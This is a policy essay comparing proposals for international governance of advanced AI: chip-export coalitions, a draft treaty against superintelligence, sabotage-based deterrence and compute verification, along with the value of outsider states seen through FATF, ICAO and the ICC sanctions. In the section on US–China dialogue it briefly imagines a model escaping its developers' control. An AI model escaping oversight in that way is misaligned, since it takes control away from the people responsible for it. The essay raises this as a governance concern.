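*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization to check whether each country supervises its AI developers to an agreed standard. Countries that pass would restrict trade with those that fail. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that accept outside checks could import the best AI chips in large numbers. The strictest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International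 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe an arrangement that needs no treaty, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They expect great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one of them control over the rest.

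| Plan | Who must be in from the start | What members accept | What outsiders lose | What happens to a holdout that goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Countries with large markets | Audits of how they regulate civilian AI | Sales of goods made with AI, and perhaps AI hardware | It stays uncertified |
| Belfield | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Rules for the largest training runs, outside checks, chip tracking | Large shipments of the best AI chips | Members go on refusing chips until it complies |
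| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Limits on training and research, monitored data centres | AI chips, chipmaking equipment and, without a licence, most other modern chips | Sanctions, then sabotage or military attack |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | At least two powers able to sabotage each other | No formal duties | Nothing, until they start a project that others fear | Sabotage, from covert action to physical strikes |

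### What would an outsider lose?

Aviation already has a system for certifying countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each government supervises its airlines, and other governments decide how to respond to a bad result. In June 2015 ICAO publicly marked Thailand as having serious safety failings. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and that December the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which barred its airlines from starting new American routes. Thailand set up a new aviation regulator, and ICAO removed the mark in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025.

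Trager and colleagues borrow from ICAO, the UN's shipping agency and FATF, which all judge countries rather than companies. Members would write penalties into their own laws. They would ban imports from uncertified countries if AI was used in the supply chain, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised hardware. A country might also have to apply both measures to earn its own certificate, so each new member would increase the trade that outsiders lose, as under the Montreal Protocol. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, says the aim is to exclude jurisdictions that fail certification from valuable trade.

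The import ban would be hard to apply. An inspector can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but a shirt looks the same whether or not its maker used AI to plan deliveries. The Montreal parties had the same difficulty with goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided banning such goods was not feasible. A coalition could instead penalise everything from an uncertified country, as Nordhaus's climate club would, but its members would then lose much more trade.

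Belfield's penalty is narrower and easier to enforce. He and his co-authors estimated that the chips in question make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Losing them would barely affect most countries but would immediately affect any that wanted to train leading models. Such a country could not rely on a stockpile, because new generations of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. In the joining condition, *A*, the access an outsider loses, is therefore large mainly for states with ambitions in AI, which are the states the agreement needs to reach. Belfield thinks members would keep to the rule because none would want developers to avoid its regulations by going to a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven.

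Scher and colleagues would deny non-members far more. Article VI of their draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, but sets "a presumption of denial" for sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. Members would also need permission to sell non-members any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or a finer one. That process dates from around 2011, and most processors in today's phones and computers use it or a finer one, so the coalition could interrupt a non-member's supply of ordinary electronics. Non-members could still rent computing power in member states under monitoring, though the commentary on the draft suggests that members could withdraw this too.

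Scher and colleagues' coalition would also restrict its members heavily, which weakens the incentive to join. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros), about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. For runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval, wherever the run takes place. The United States and China are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which can amend the treaty without a vote of the other member states. A government that resents the unequal rules of the NPT would resent these more. In return for joining, a state could keep running existing AI models and import chips, and the coalition might offer it security and access to AI infrastructure.

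### What would happen to a holdout that went ahead?

Neither Belfield nor Trager and colleagues propose any penalty beyond exclusion, and a state that later complied could regain its access. Scher and colleagues do not think exclusion is enough, because they believe one superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. They compare the danger to that of a large nuclear war.

Article XII of their draft therefore permits "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that a state or another actor, "whether a Party or a non-Party", is building superintelligence or is about to. Members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies. They may then disrupt the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its data centres. They must publicly state what would end the operation, and they may not use it to change a government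 or take territory. Other members promise not to retaliate. A state that leaves the treaty must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Members may still attack it afterwards if it works on superintelligence.

The limits on Protective Actions would be hard to enforce against the strongest members. A member may act on its own judgement, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. A holdout would have reason to see the article as permission for those two countries to attack it.

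Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the 2025 strikes on Iran and Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly came from the United States and Israel and wrecked centrifuges at Natanz around 2010. They add that a precedent shows a measure is possible, not that it works. Stuxnet did not start a war, which is some evidence that a coalition can sabotage a project without starting one. However, it delayed Iran only briefly. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, but it did so quickly and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

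*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on sabotage that no treaty authorises. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can already sabotage large AI projects, for instance by cyberattack, and that a government whose project is vulnerable has less reason to race. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers, much as Cold War theorists described mutual assured destruction, rather than calling for attacks.

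The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack because some of its weapons will survive, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds. It can deter only if

*time to notice + time to decide + time to prepare < time the project needs*

Suppose a decisive training run takes 100 days. If a rival's spies notice it after 60 days, its leaders take 20 days to decide to attack, and its hackers need 30 days to get into the network, the attack comes ten days after the run ends. A government that expected this would not be deterred, however vulnerable its data centres were. If the rival already had access to the network, it could act in time, so each side has a reason to break into the other's systems in peacetime.

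Better security would also weaken this kind of deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only way left to stop them, which would be dangerously unstable. But a coalition needs better security to stop holdouts from stealing models, and security that keeps a model from North Korea also makes its owner harder for China to deter. Still, the paper does not count mutual sabotage threats as racing, since they would slow both sides down.

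### How would members check what chips are doing?

To certify a country, auditors would mostly examine its laws and regulators. This needs no new technology, but FATF's record suggests that many countries would pass good laws and apply them badly. Belfield would begin with a registry of advanced chips, which he thinks could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. He would then add random audits, and later security features built into the chips.

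Scher and colleagues would go much further, because they want to rule out secret projects. Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared and monitored facility. They chose that limit because 16 H100s would need about two years to perform the 10²⁴ operations at which the ban begins, whereas 1,000 would need less than 12 days. They think intelligence agencies could probably find 10,000 chips in one place, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

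Even 16 chips could become dangerous as training methods improve. At the slowest rate that Barnett cites, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 10²² after four years, which 16 chips can perform in a week. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that members also ban research into more efficient training, and check compliance by interviewing researchers and offering asylum to whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. But a graduate student with an ordinary computer might also find more efficient methods, and the ban would not apply to researchers in states that refuse to join.

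Many of the technical methods for checking chips are not ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 of them, including these:

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspection, electricity monitoring, cloud companies' billing records |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, identity checks on customers, location checks by signal delay |
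| Needs research | Tamper-resistant operation counters, proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large training run only after several governments approve it |

The methods that are ready give only a rough picture. A large training run draws a lot of power for weeks, but so does a climate simulation. Software that also analyses network traffic and processor use has recognised undisguised AI training with 95% accuracy in tests, but Ansari notes that no one has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

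Proof of training could be much more precise. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used between them. An inspector picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the training for each on trusted computers, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. If one interval in a hundred is false, an inspector who repeats 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval. Inspectors could use this method to catch a lie about a declared training run, but they would have no record of an undeclared run to check.

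Counters inside the chip would be harder for an operator to evade. One design would put 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, using less than 1% of the transistors on an H100. They would track how much work the chip had done and disable it when its licence ran out. Ansari cites estimates that such features would take chip companies 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so a coalition that started now would wait five and a half to eight years. He concludes that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. He thinks they should aim to make tampering visible, as the IAEA's seals do, because it is unrealistic to make tampering impossible for a state.

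Supporters of strict limits mostly accept this. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would use some of the same devices, but concede that not all of them are ready, particularly those that require hardware changes. Scher and colleagues would start instead with human inspectors, who would work in the data centres continuously, much as American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. If the inspectors could not tell what a chip was doing, the operator would have to switch it off. Foreign inspectors could have less physical access to military sites, though these are the sites where a state would most want to hide a project.

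Inspections of this kind need the host state's consent, so the coalition would have to rely instead on satellites, spies and defectors to monitor holdouts.

### What if the holdout is a great power that makes its own chips?

China would be especially hard to pressure into joining. It has factories that can make AI chips, a large domestic market, and nuclear weapons that make an attack on its data centres very dangerous. It could also retaliate against trade penalties by withholding rare earths, as it did in 2025.

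Certification would probably be the first part of the plan to fail. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but has never put it on its current blacklist or grey list. An AI organisation would find it just as hard to deny certification to China or the United States. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a certified government could still train a model for its army.

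Denying chips to a great power would slow it but not stop it. Belfield wrote in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small and that China was years, if not decades, from a chip industry of its own. The estimates of smuggled chips and of Huawei's output in 2026 make that look too confident, although Chinese chips are still slower. He also thought China would probably stay out of an international AI agency because of its rivalry with the United States, its anger over the chip controls and Western fears of spying.

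Belfield answers that his agreement would at least give China a way back, because it could buy the chips if it accepted the safeguards. This conditional access gives China little reason to join if it does not want to depend on the chips, or if it can get them without accepting the safeguards. When Washington allowed sales of the H200 for a fee, it asked for no safeguards on how buyers trained their models.

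### Starting with the United States and China

Scher and colleagues address the hard case, China, by making it a founding member. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about other states, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They think the two countries together have enough influence to bring in nearly every other state. Russia and North Korea have escaped the worst of their sanctions largely by trading with China, so a coalition that included China would remove the main way around its rules.

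The coalition would then have to worry that one of its founders might cheat or leave. Under the draft, a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. But no member has ever requested one, so a stronger rule doesn't guarantee that governments will use it. Scher and colleagues rely more on each founder's own intelligence service, which would receive all the information the coalition collected.

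They also suggest ways to make leaving harder. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or keep important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Ansari rates remote shutdown as politically speculative because it would give whoever controlled it enormous power over other states. The Chinese army and the Pentagon seem unlikely to accept such a switch for their own chips.

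Whether two great powers would agree to stop depends largely on how dangerous they think the technology is. Suppose a government values being first at 100 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If the chance of catastrophe is *x*, going ahead is worth

*100(1 − x) − 1,000x*

The expected gain from going ahead is positive only when *x* is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. A government that puts the risk at 2% expects a gain of 78, and one that puts it at 20% expects a loss of 120. The second government would hold back without being threatened if it could verify that its rival was holding back too. The first would hold back only if it faced a very large penalty. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and they believe leaders who understood the danger would act. They admit that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

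Two rivals can also restrain themselves without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later. Neither side inspected the other. But both were giving up weapons they no longer much wanted, and American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised. An informal limit on AI training runs would require each country to give up something it wants badly, and each would be less able to see whether the other had complied.

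The United States and China are still far from agreeing to any such limit. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, when the United States also restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad.

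A channel for incidents is useful in itself, since a model that escaped its developers' control could look like an attack. It also resembles the first steps Scher and colleagues recommend, including AI hotlines between the two governments and international standards for chip security. But the two governments have announced nothing that limits what either may train or lets one inspect the other.

### Could middle powers act without them?

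If the United States and China both refuse to stop, other countries still control supplies that neither could easily replace, including Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. Belfield considers what American allies might do if Washington built advanced AI without them. He argues that they could pool the Dutch and East Asian chip industries, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia, and slow the American project by withholding these resources from it.

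A similar group could in principle demand safety rules from both great powers and refuse chips to either one that would not accept them. The weak point is *p*, the chance that the group would carry out the threat. Belfield himself calls a project without the United States very much a second-best option, because the East Asian countries rely on American protection against China. The United States also has direct leverage over ASML, and the failure of INSTEX, the European channel for trade with Iran, suggests that European companies would not risk defying Washington. Middle powers would probably achieve more by using their position to bargain for a say in an American-led coalition than by trying to coerce the United States.

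The coalition Washington is actually building is about supply rather than safety. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the minerals, energy, factories and chips that AI depends on. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. The Netherlands attended the first meeting without signing, and Taiwan attended as a guest.

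Pax Silica includes many of the countries that Belfield would need for a Secure Chips Agreement, and its members could use it to coordinate on smuggling or export rules. But its declaration is not legally binding and sets no safety standard for AI, so a member could train a dangerous model without breaking the group's rules, and an outsider would not earn entry by accepting strict limits on dangerous AI. Members promise to depend less on unreliable suppliers, and most want to build more data centres, not to limit what is trained in them.

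## Does a coalition with leverage leave the checks that a worldwide regime would remove?

All four plans for governing AI would leave some states outside, at least at first, and most of the planners treat that as a defect. But outside states also protect against a danger Bostrom sees in a world government, that nobody could escape or correct it. A state outside a regime can shelter people whom members persecute, publish what members hide, try other rules, and refuse a mistaken order. A coalition keeps these checks only if outsiders stay free to exercise them, and the pressure that makes outsiders give up a weapon may also make them adopt the coalition's other rules.

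### What are outsiders good for?

On 28 April 1986 workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected radioactive dust that had blown in from the Soviet Union, where a reactor at Chernobyl had exploded two days earlier. Sweden was free to question Moscow because it was outside Soviet control, and after it did so, Moscow admitted the accident that evening.

States can also improve an order by threatening to stop enforcing it. In 1992 the UN Security Council banned flights to and from Libya to make it hand over two men accused of blowing up an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In June 1998 African governments announced that they would stop enforcing the ban unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. The two governments accepted in August. The suspects reached the Netherlands the following April, and a court there convicted one of them. There were other pressures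 for a compromise, but the African threat made it harder to refuse.

An invented example shows when outsiders are worth the risk. Suppose a coalition bans a kind of medical research, and there is a 10% chance that the ban is a mistake that leads to 100,000 deaths a year. Two outsiders continue the research, and if the ban is a mistake, they reveal it ten years sooner. Letting them continue therefore saves 100,000 lives on average. But each outsider also has a 0.1% chance every year of causing an accident. If each accident would kill 10,000 people, accidents would kill about 600 people on average over 30 years, so the coalition should leave the outsiders alone. If each would kill 10 million, the average rises to about 600,000 deaths, and the coalition should stop them. The case for tolerating outsiders is therefore strong for most rules and weak for rules against contagious pathogens.

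A state can shelter a dissident only if it refuses to cooperate with the government pursuing him. Ales Bialiatski, a Belarusian human rights campaigner who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, kept his organisation's money in personal accounts in Poland and Lithuania after Belarus stopped recognising the group. Both countries gave Belarus his bank records at its request, and in 2011 Belarus used them to bring tax charges against him. Reimer (2026) explains in *The FATF's Long Shadow Over Civic Space* that authorities in countries with sound courts usually assume foreign requests are honest, because checking each one takes time. Poland and Lithuania later apologised and suspended their legal assistance treaties with Belarus.

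### How governments have used FATF's rules against critics

Most governments that have promised to follow FATF's rules have no vote on them. A government that wants to silence a newspaper can use tools the rules require, including an office that collects financial records, a law against terrorist financing, and the power to freeze suspicious money quickly.

*Suppression Laundering*, an earlier study by Stephen Reimer published by the London think tank RUSI, documented 126 targets of such abuse in 34 countries between 2013 and 2023. Half of the cases involved no charity or other non-profit. The targets were journalists, individual activists, opposition politicians and a few business people. Most of the governments were authoritarian or partly so, but a handful were democracies. Prosecutors often had little evidence and did not need a conviction, because long detention before trial or a frozen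 bank account was enough to stop the target's work.

Some governments have also cited FATF, or the fight against financial crime more generally, to justify new laws on charities. Reimer's 2026 study describes several:

| Place | What the government proposed or did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | A bill restricting private voluntary organisations, supposedly to comply with FATF | It lapsed after campaigners appealed to the World Bank, but a new version became law in 2025 |
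| Slovakia | A 2025 law on non-profit organisations, presented as carrying out FATF's recommendations | The constitutional court struck it down |
| Republika Srpska, part of Bosnia and Herzegovina | A 2025 law creating a special register of non-profit organisations | Bosnia's constitutional court suspended it |
| Hungary | A 2025 bill telling banks to look for foreign donations and to check charity leaders as closely as politicians | The bankers' association called compliance impossible, and the government postponed the vote |
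| Georgia | A 2026 law imposing heavier penalties for money laundering linked to political activity | It is in force, and exiled groups fear that Georgia will request their bank records |

FATF did not ask for any of these measures, and governments that want to silence critics have other ways to do so. RUSI's list has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of the 126 would have escaped punishment without FATF. Uganda provides better evidence of a link. Its finance minister received a warning letter in 2012, and parliament passed a law against money laundering the next year. In December 2020, weeks before an election, prosecutors charged the human rights lawyer Nicholas Opiyo with money laundering, then dropped the case in 2021. The government would probably have harassed him anyway, but international pressure helped give it a charge that looked respectable.

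In the Philippines, FATF's demands may have encouraged the abuse more directly. The action plan the country accepted when FATF put it on the grey list in 2021 called for more terrorist financing investigations and prosecutions. FATF took the country off the list in February 2025, while the government was prosecuting development workers for terrorist financing. According to The Diplomat (2025), FATF only reminded the government in its report that its measures should be "appropriately applied" and should not disrupt legitimate groups. Some of the cases may be sound, but a demand for more prosecutions also gives the government a reason to bring weak ones.

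### FATF's response

FATF acknowledges the problem. It told Berwick, a Reuters reporter who investigated such cases in 2021, that using its standards to suppress legitimate organisations was "a matter of grave concern". It had started a project that year on four kinds of harm: banks dropping whole groups of customers, people losing access to finance, unfair treatment of charities, and violations of human rights such as the right to a fair hearing. In November 2023 it rewrote Recommendation 8, its rule on charities, because countries had applied what FATF's *Non-profit organisations* calls "disproportionate measures".

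In 2025 FATF added a complaints procedure that covers only harm to non-profit organisations, so half of the cases on RUSI's list would fall outside it. *Mitigating the unintended consequences of the FATF Standards*, from MONEYVAL, the European regional body that applies FATF's rules, says that countries, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank can use the procedure to raise concerns about another country. Charities cannot open a case, but ECNL's *FATF unintended consequences process* (2025), a guide for such groups, says that they can supply evidence and propose solutions once a case is open. A charity in an authoritarian state would therefore need a foreign government, the IMF or the World Bank to raise a concern about its own government.

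RUSI proposes that FATF's assessors count misuse of the rules as non-compliance, which could lower a country's grades and help put it on a list. That would be a strong remedy, because governments have changed their laws out of fear of the grey list. The proposal would also require FATF's members to judge whether each other's prosecutions are political, which they have so far avoided.

### Caution that harms people who broke no rule

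Banks can cut off honest customers even when no government intends it. Suppose an aid charity's account earns a bank $500 a year, and the bank sees one chance in 100,000 that a payment will reach an armed group and cost the bank a $100 million fine. The expected fine is $1,000, more than the account earns, so the bank closes it, though the charity is almost certainly honest. FATF conceded in its *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) that such closures remained a challenge despite years of guidance against them.

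A written exemption can reduce a bank's legal risk. In 2022 the Security Council exempted humanitarian work from the asset freezes in all its sanctions regimes, and in 2024 it kept the exemption in place for sanctions aimed at terrorists. But the aid agency NRC was still asking FATF afterwards to address banks' reluctance to handle humanitarian transfers. An exemption does not help if a bank would spend more on working out what it covers than it would lose by dropping the customer.

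This caution also affected Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court (ICC), after the United States sanctioned her in 2025. She lost access to her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped answering her, according to WTOP News' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court’s president* (2026). Unlike the charity in the example, she was the intended target, but her family and her dealings outside the United States suffered too.

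### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The ICC tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Its 125 member states do not include the United States, Russia, China or Israel, but it can try people of any nationality for crimes committed on a member's territory. It has issued arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children and for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over the war in Gaza. Both deny wrongdoing.

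In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on people who help the International Criminal Court (ICC) pursue Americans or citizens of allies that have not joined it. By August 2026 the United States had sanctioned nine of the court's 18 judges, including its president, Tomoko Akane. On 9 October it sanctioned the court itself. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains that Americans may no longer deal with the ICC without a licence, and that foreign companies that support it risk sanctions. A temporary licence lets most routine dealings continue until 7 April 2027. The State Department says it may change that period depending on whether member states make "meaningful progress" on American concerns.

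The American legal argument against the ICC resembles the case for outsiders. Marc Weller's article *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) sets out the principle that no state has to accept the judgement of an international body it has not agreed to. On this view, the court's 125 members wrote rules for themselves and applied them to everybody else. Weller replies that any country may try a foreigner for a crime committed on its soil, and that all countries may try anyone for the gravest crimes, so a group of them should be able to hand that power to a shared court. His reply is persuasive for crimes on members' territory, since a soldier who commits a murder abroad is normally subject to local law unless the host has agreed otherwise.

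The US method is harder to defend as an outsider's self-protection, because the United States could refuse to hand anyone over, as it always has. Instead it is using its control of the dollar and of widely used software to stop other countries from running their own court, and it has said it will press them to leave. Seven countries have announced their withdrawal in the past year, according to Associated Press figures in Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*. Some may have had other reasons, such as fear of an investigation.

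The court has prepared for prolonged pressure. It has replaced Microsoft's programs with open-source software, paid part of its staff's salaries in advance, and moved its money out of dollars and American banks. It now uses only a few banks that will make payments without American links, according to UNN's *The ICC called on the European Commission to urgently determine its position*. A project to give victims medical care has been delayed by more than a year because a partner organisation withdrew.

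The European Union could forbid its companies to obey the American sanctions by extending its blocking statute, which it has used over Cuba, Iran and Libya. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) urges the Commission to do so before the licence expires, but by early December it had not. The statute persuaded few European firms to keep trading with Iran. Amnesty International and another rights group have proposed an account at the European Central Bank, which looks more promising because that bank has much less to fear from American regulators than a commercial one does.

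Member states met in The Hague from 30 November to decide how to respond. Diplomats quoted in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026), a Reuters report, said members were unlikely to agree to blanket immunity for citizens of non-members, but the court's power over sitting heads of state could be "clarified". Another idea is to exempt soldiers on international missions. Human Rights Watch says in *ICC* (2026) that the American demands would in effect let Washington choose whom the court may prosecute. The organisation is not neutral, since it is suing the Trump administration over the sanctions, but the concessions under discussion do match what Washington has asked for.

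One government imposed these sanctions under its own emergency powers, without a coalition vote, using the financial hubs that had helped bring Iran to negotiate over its nuclear programme. A government that controls a chokepoint can use it for purposes other than the one other countries accepted. An AI coalition that relied on American chips, cloud services or models would face the same risk, as allies found in June 2026 when Washington briefly cut their access to two of Anthropic's models along with everyone else's.

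### States between the blocs

Countries with ties to both the United States and China can resist one power by threatening to move closer to the other. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India, which Tran calls technological swing states. They put off commitments until they can see which side's technology and rules will prevail. They cooperate with one power in some fields but not others. They also try to write standards that both sides can accept.

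Tran thinks uncertainty about AI gives these states influence. If Washington and Beijing cannot check each other's claims about their models, they may accept an auditor in a third country whose institutions both trust. This would fit the plan for data centres on neutral ground in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Neither power has yet submitted a leading model to such an auditor, so Tran's view remains a prediction.

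She also says that staying non-aligned is harder than in the Cold War, because trade, finance and technology now tie every country to both powers. India's experience supports her, since its sales of sensitive electronics to Russia collapsed after the US Treasury reportedly warned Indian banks. A swing state may stay free to vote and speak but lose its freedom to trade.

Whether such a state is a safeguard or a leak depends partly on what passes through it. Malaysia's data centres have let Chinese companies use chips they could not buy, and trading firms in Dubai handled centrifuge parts for the Khan network. A country that takes in a journalist or publishes a suppressed safety report does little harm to a coalition's security. Banking is a harder case, because the secrecy that would have protected Bialiatski also protects arms dealers. A coalition could ask such states to control a short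 list of goods but leave them free to refuse requests about people.

### Can a coalition limit its own power?

Whether the checks remain depends mostly on what the coalition controls. An inspector who weighs uranium or counts chips learns almost nothing about citizens. Stopping the spread of knowledge requires watching people, so Scher and colleagues' ban on research into more efficient training would involve interviewing researchers. A coalition that controls only physical inputs can therefore leave outsiders' newspapers, courts and universities alone.

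However, controls on physical inputs do not always stay narrow. Under the American rule of November 2026, exporters must find out who rents computing power from foreign data centres and who ultimately owns those customers. DNA suppliers that screen orders also check the buyer. Both checks resemble the ones FATF requires of banks, and a government could misuse the records in similar ways. If training becomes efficient enough for a small cluster to produce a dangerous model, inspectors would have to inspect many more buildings and would learn much more about the people inside.

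One written limit on a coalition's power is to give the affected states a vote. Since 1990 major decisions under the Montreal Protocol have needed a majority of both the developing and the industrialised members, so neither group can impose new controls on the other. FATF has invited a few outside governments to its meetings as guests since 2024, but its members still decide whom to list. This matters when a member has a dispute with an outsider. In 2021 TRT World, Turkey's state broadcaster, reported that India, a member, had openly admitted using its influence to push Pakistan, a non-member, onto the grey list.

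A right of appeal can work even against a worldwide regime if someone outside the regime's control forces it to hear appeals. In 2001 the UN Security Council required every country to freeze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman it linked to al-Qaeda, without letting him see the evidence. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's freeze because he had been given no chance to defend himself. The next year the Council created an ombudsperson to review its sanctions list, and it took Kadi off the list in 2012. RUSI suggests that FATF create a similar office.

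Appeals to Interpol's review body also give people some protection. Over ten years, about 700 people appealed against Russian requests for their arrest, and at least 400 won, according to leaked data that Reimer cites. But some had already spent months in prison, and police forces can bypass the reviewers by sending each other direct messages.

Expiry dates help only if they apply to the penalty. The Security Council put no end date on its 1990 sanctions against Iraq, so any permanent member could keep them in force by vetoing their removal. With an end date, supporters would have had to win a new vote to keep them. In the ICC's case, the permission to deal with the court expires, so the penalty becomes harsher if no one acts. End dates also have a drawback. Because the UN panel that monitored North Korea needed regular renewal, Russia was able to end it with a single veto.

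These limits bind a coalition's shared institutions, but not a strong member acting under its own law. Congress or an American court could restrain Washington, and the rights groups' lawsuit in New York will test whether a court will. The members could also agree to cut off anyone's access to chips only if the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan all consent, and divide control of the necessary machines and software so that none could act alone. That would protect outsiders from one member's quarrels, but it would also let any of the three block action against a dangerous holdout.
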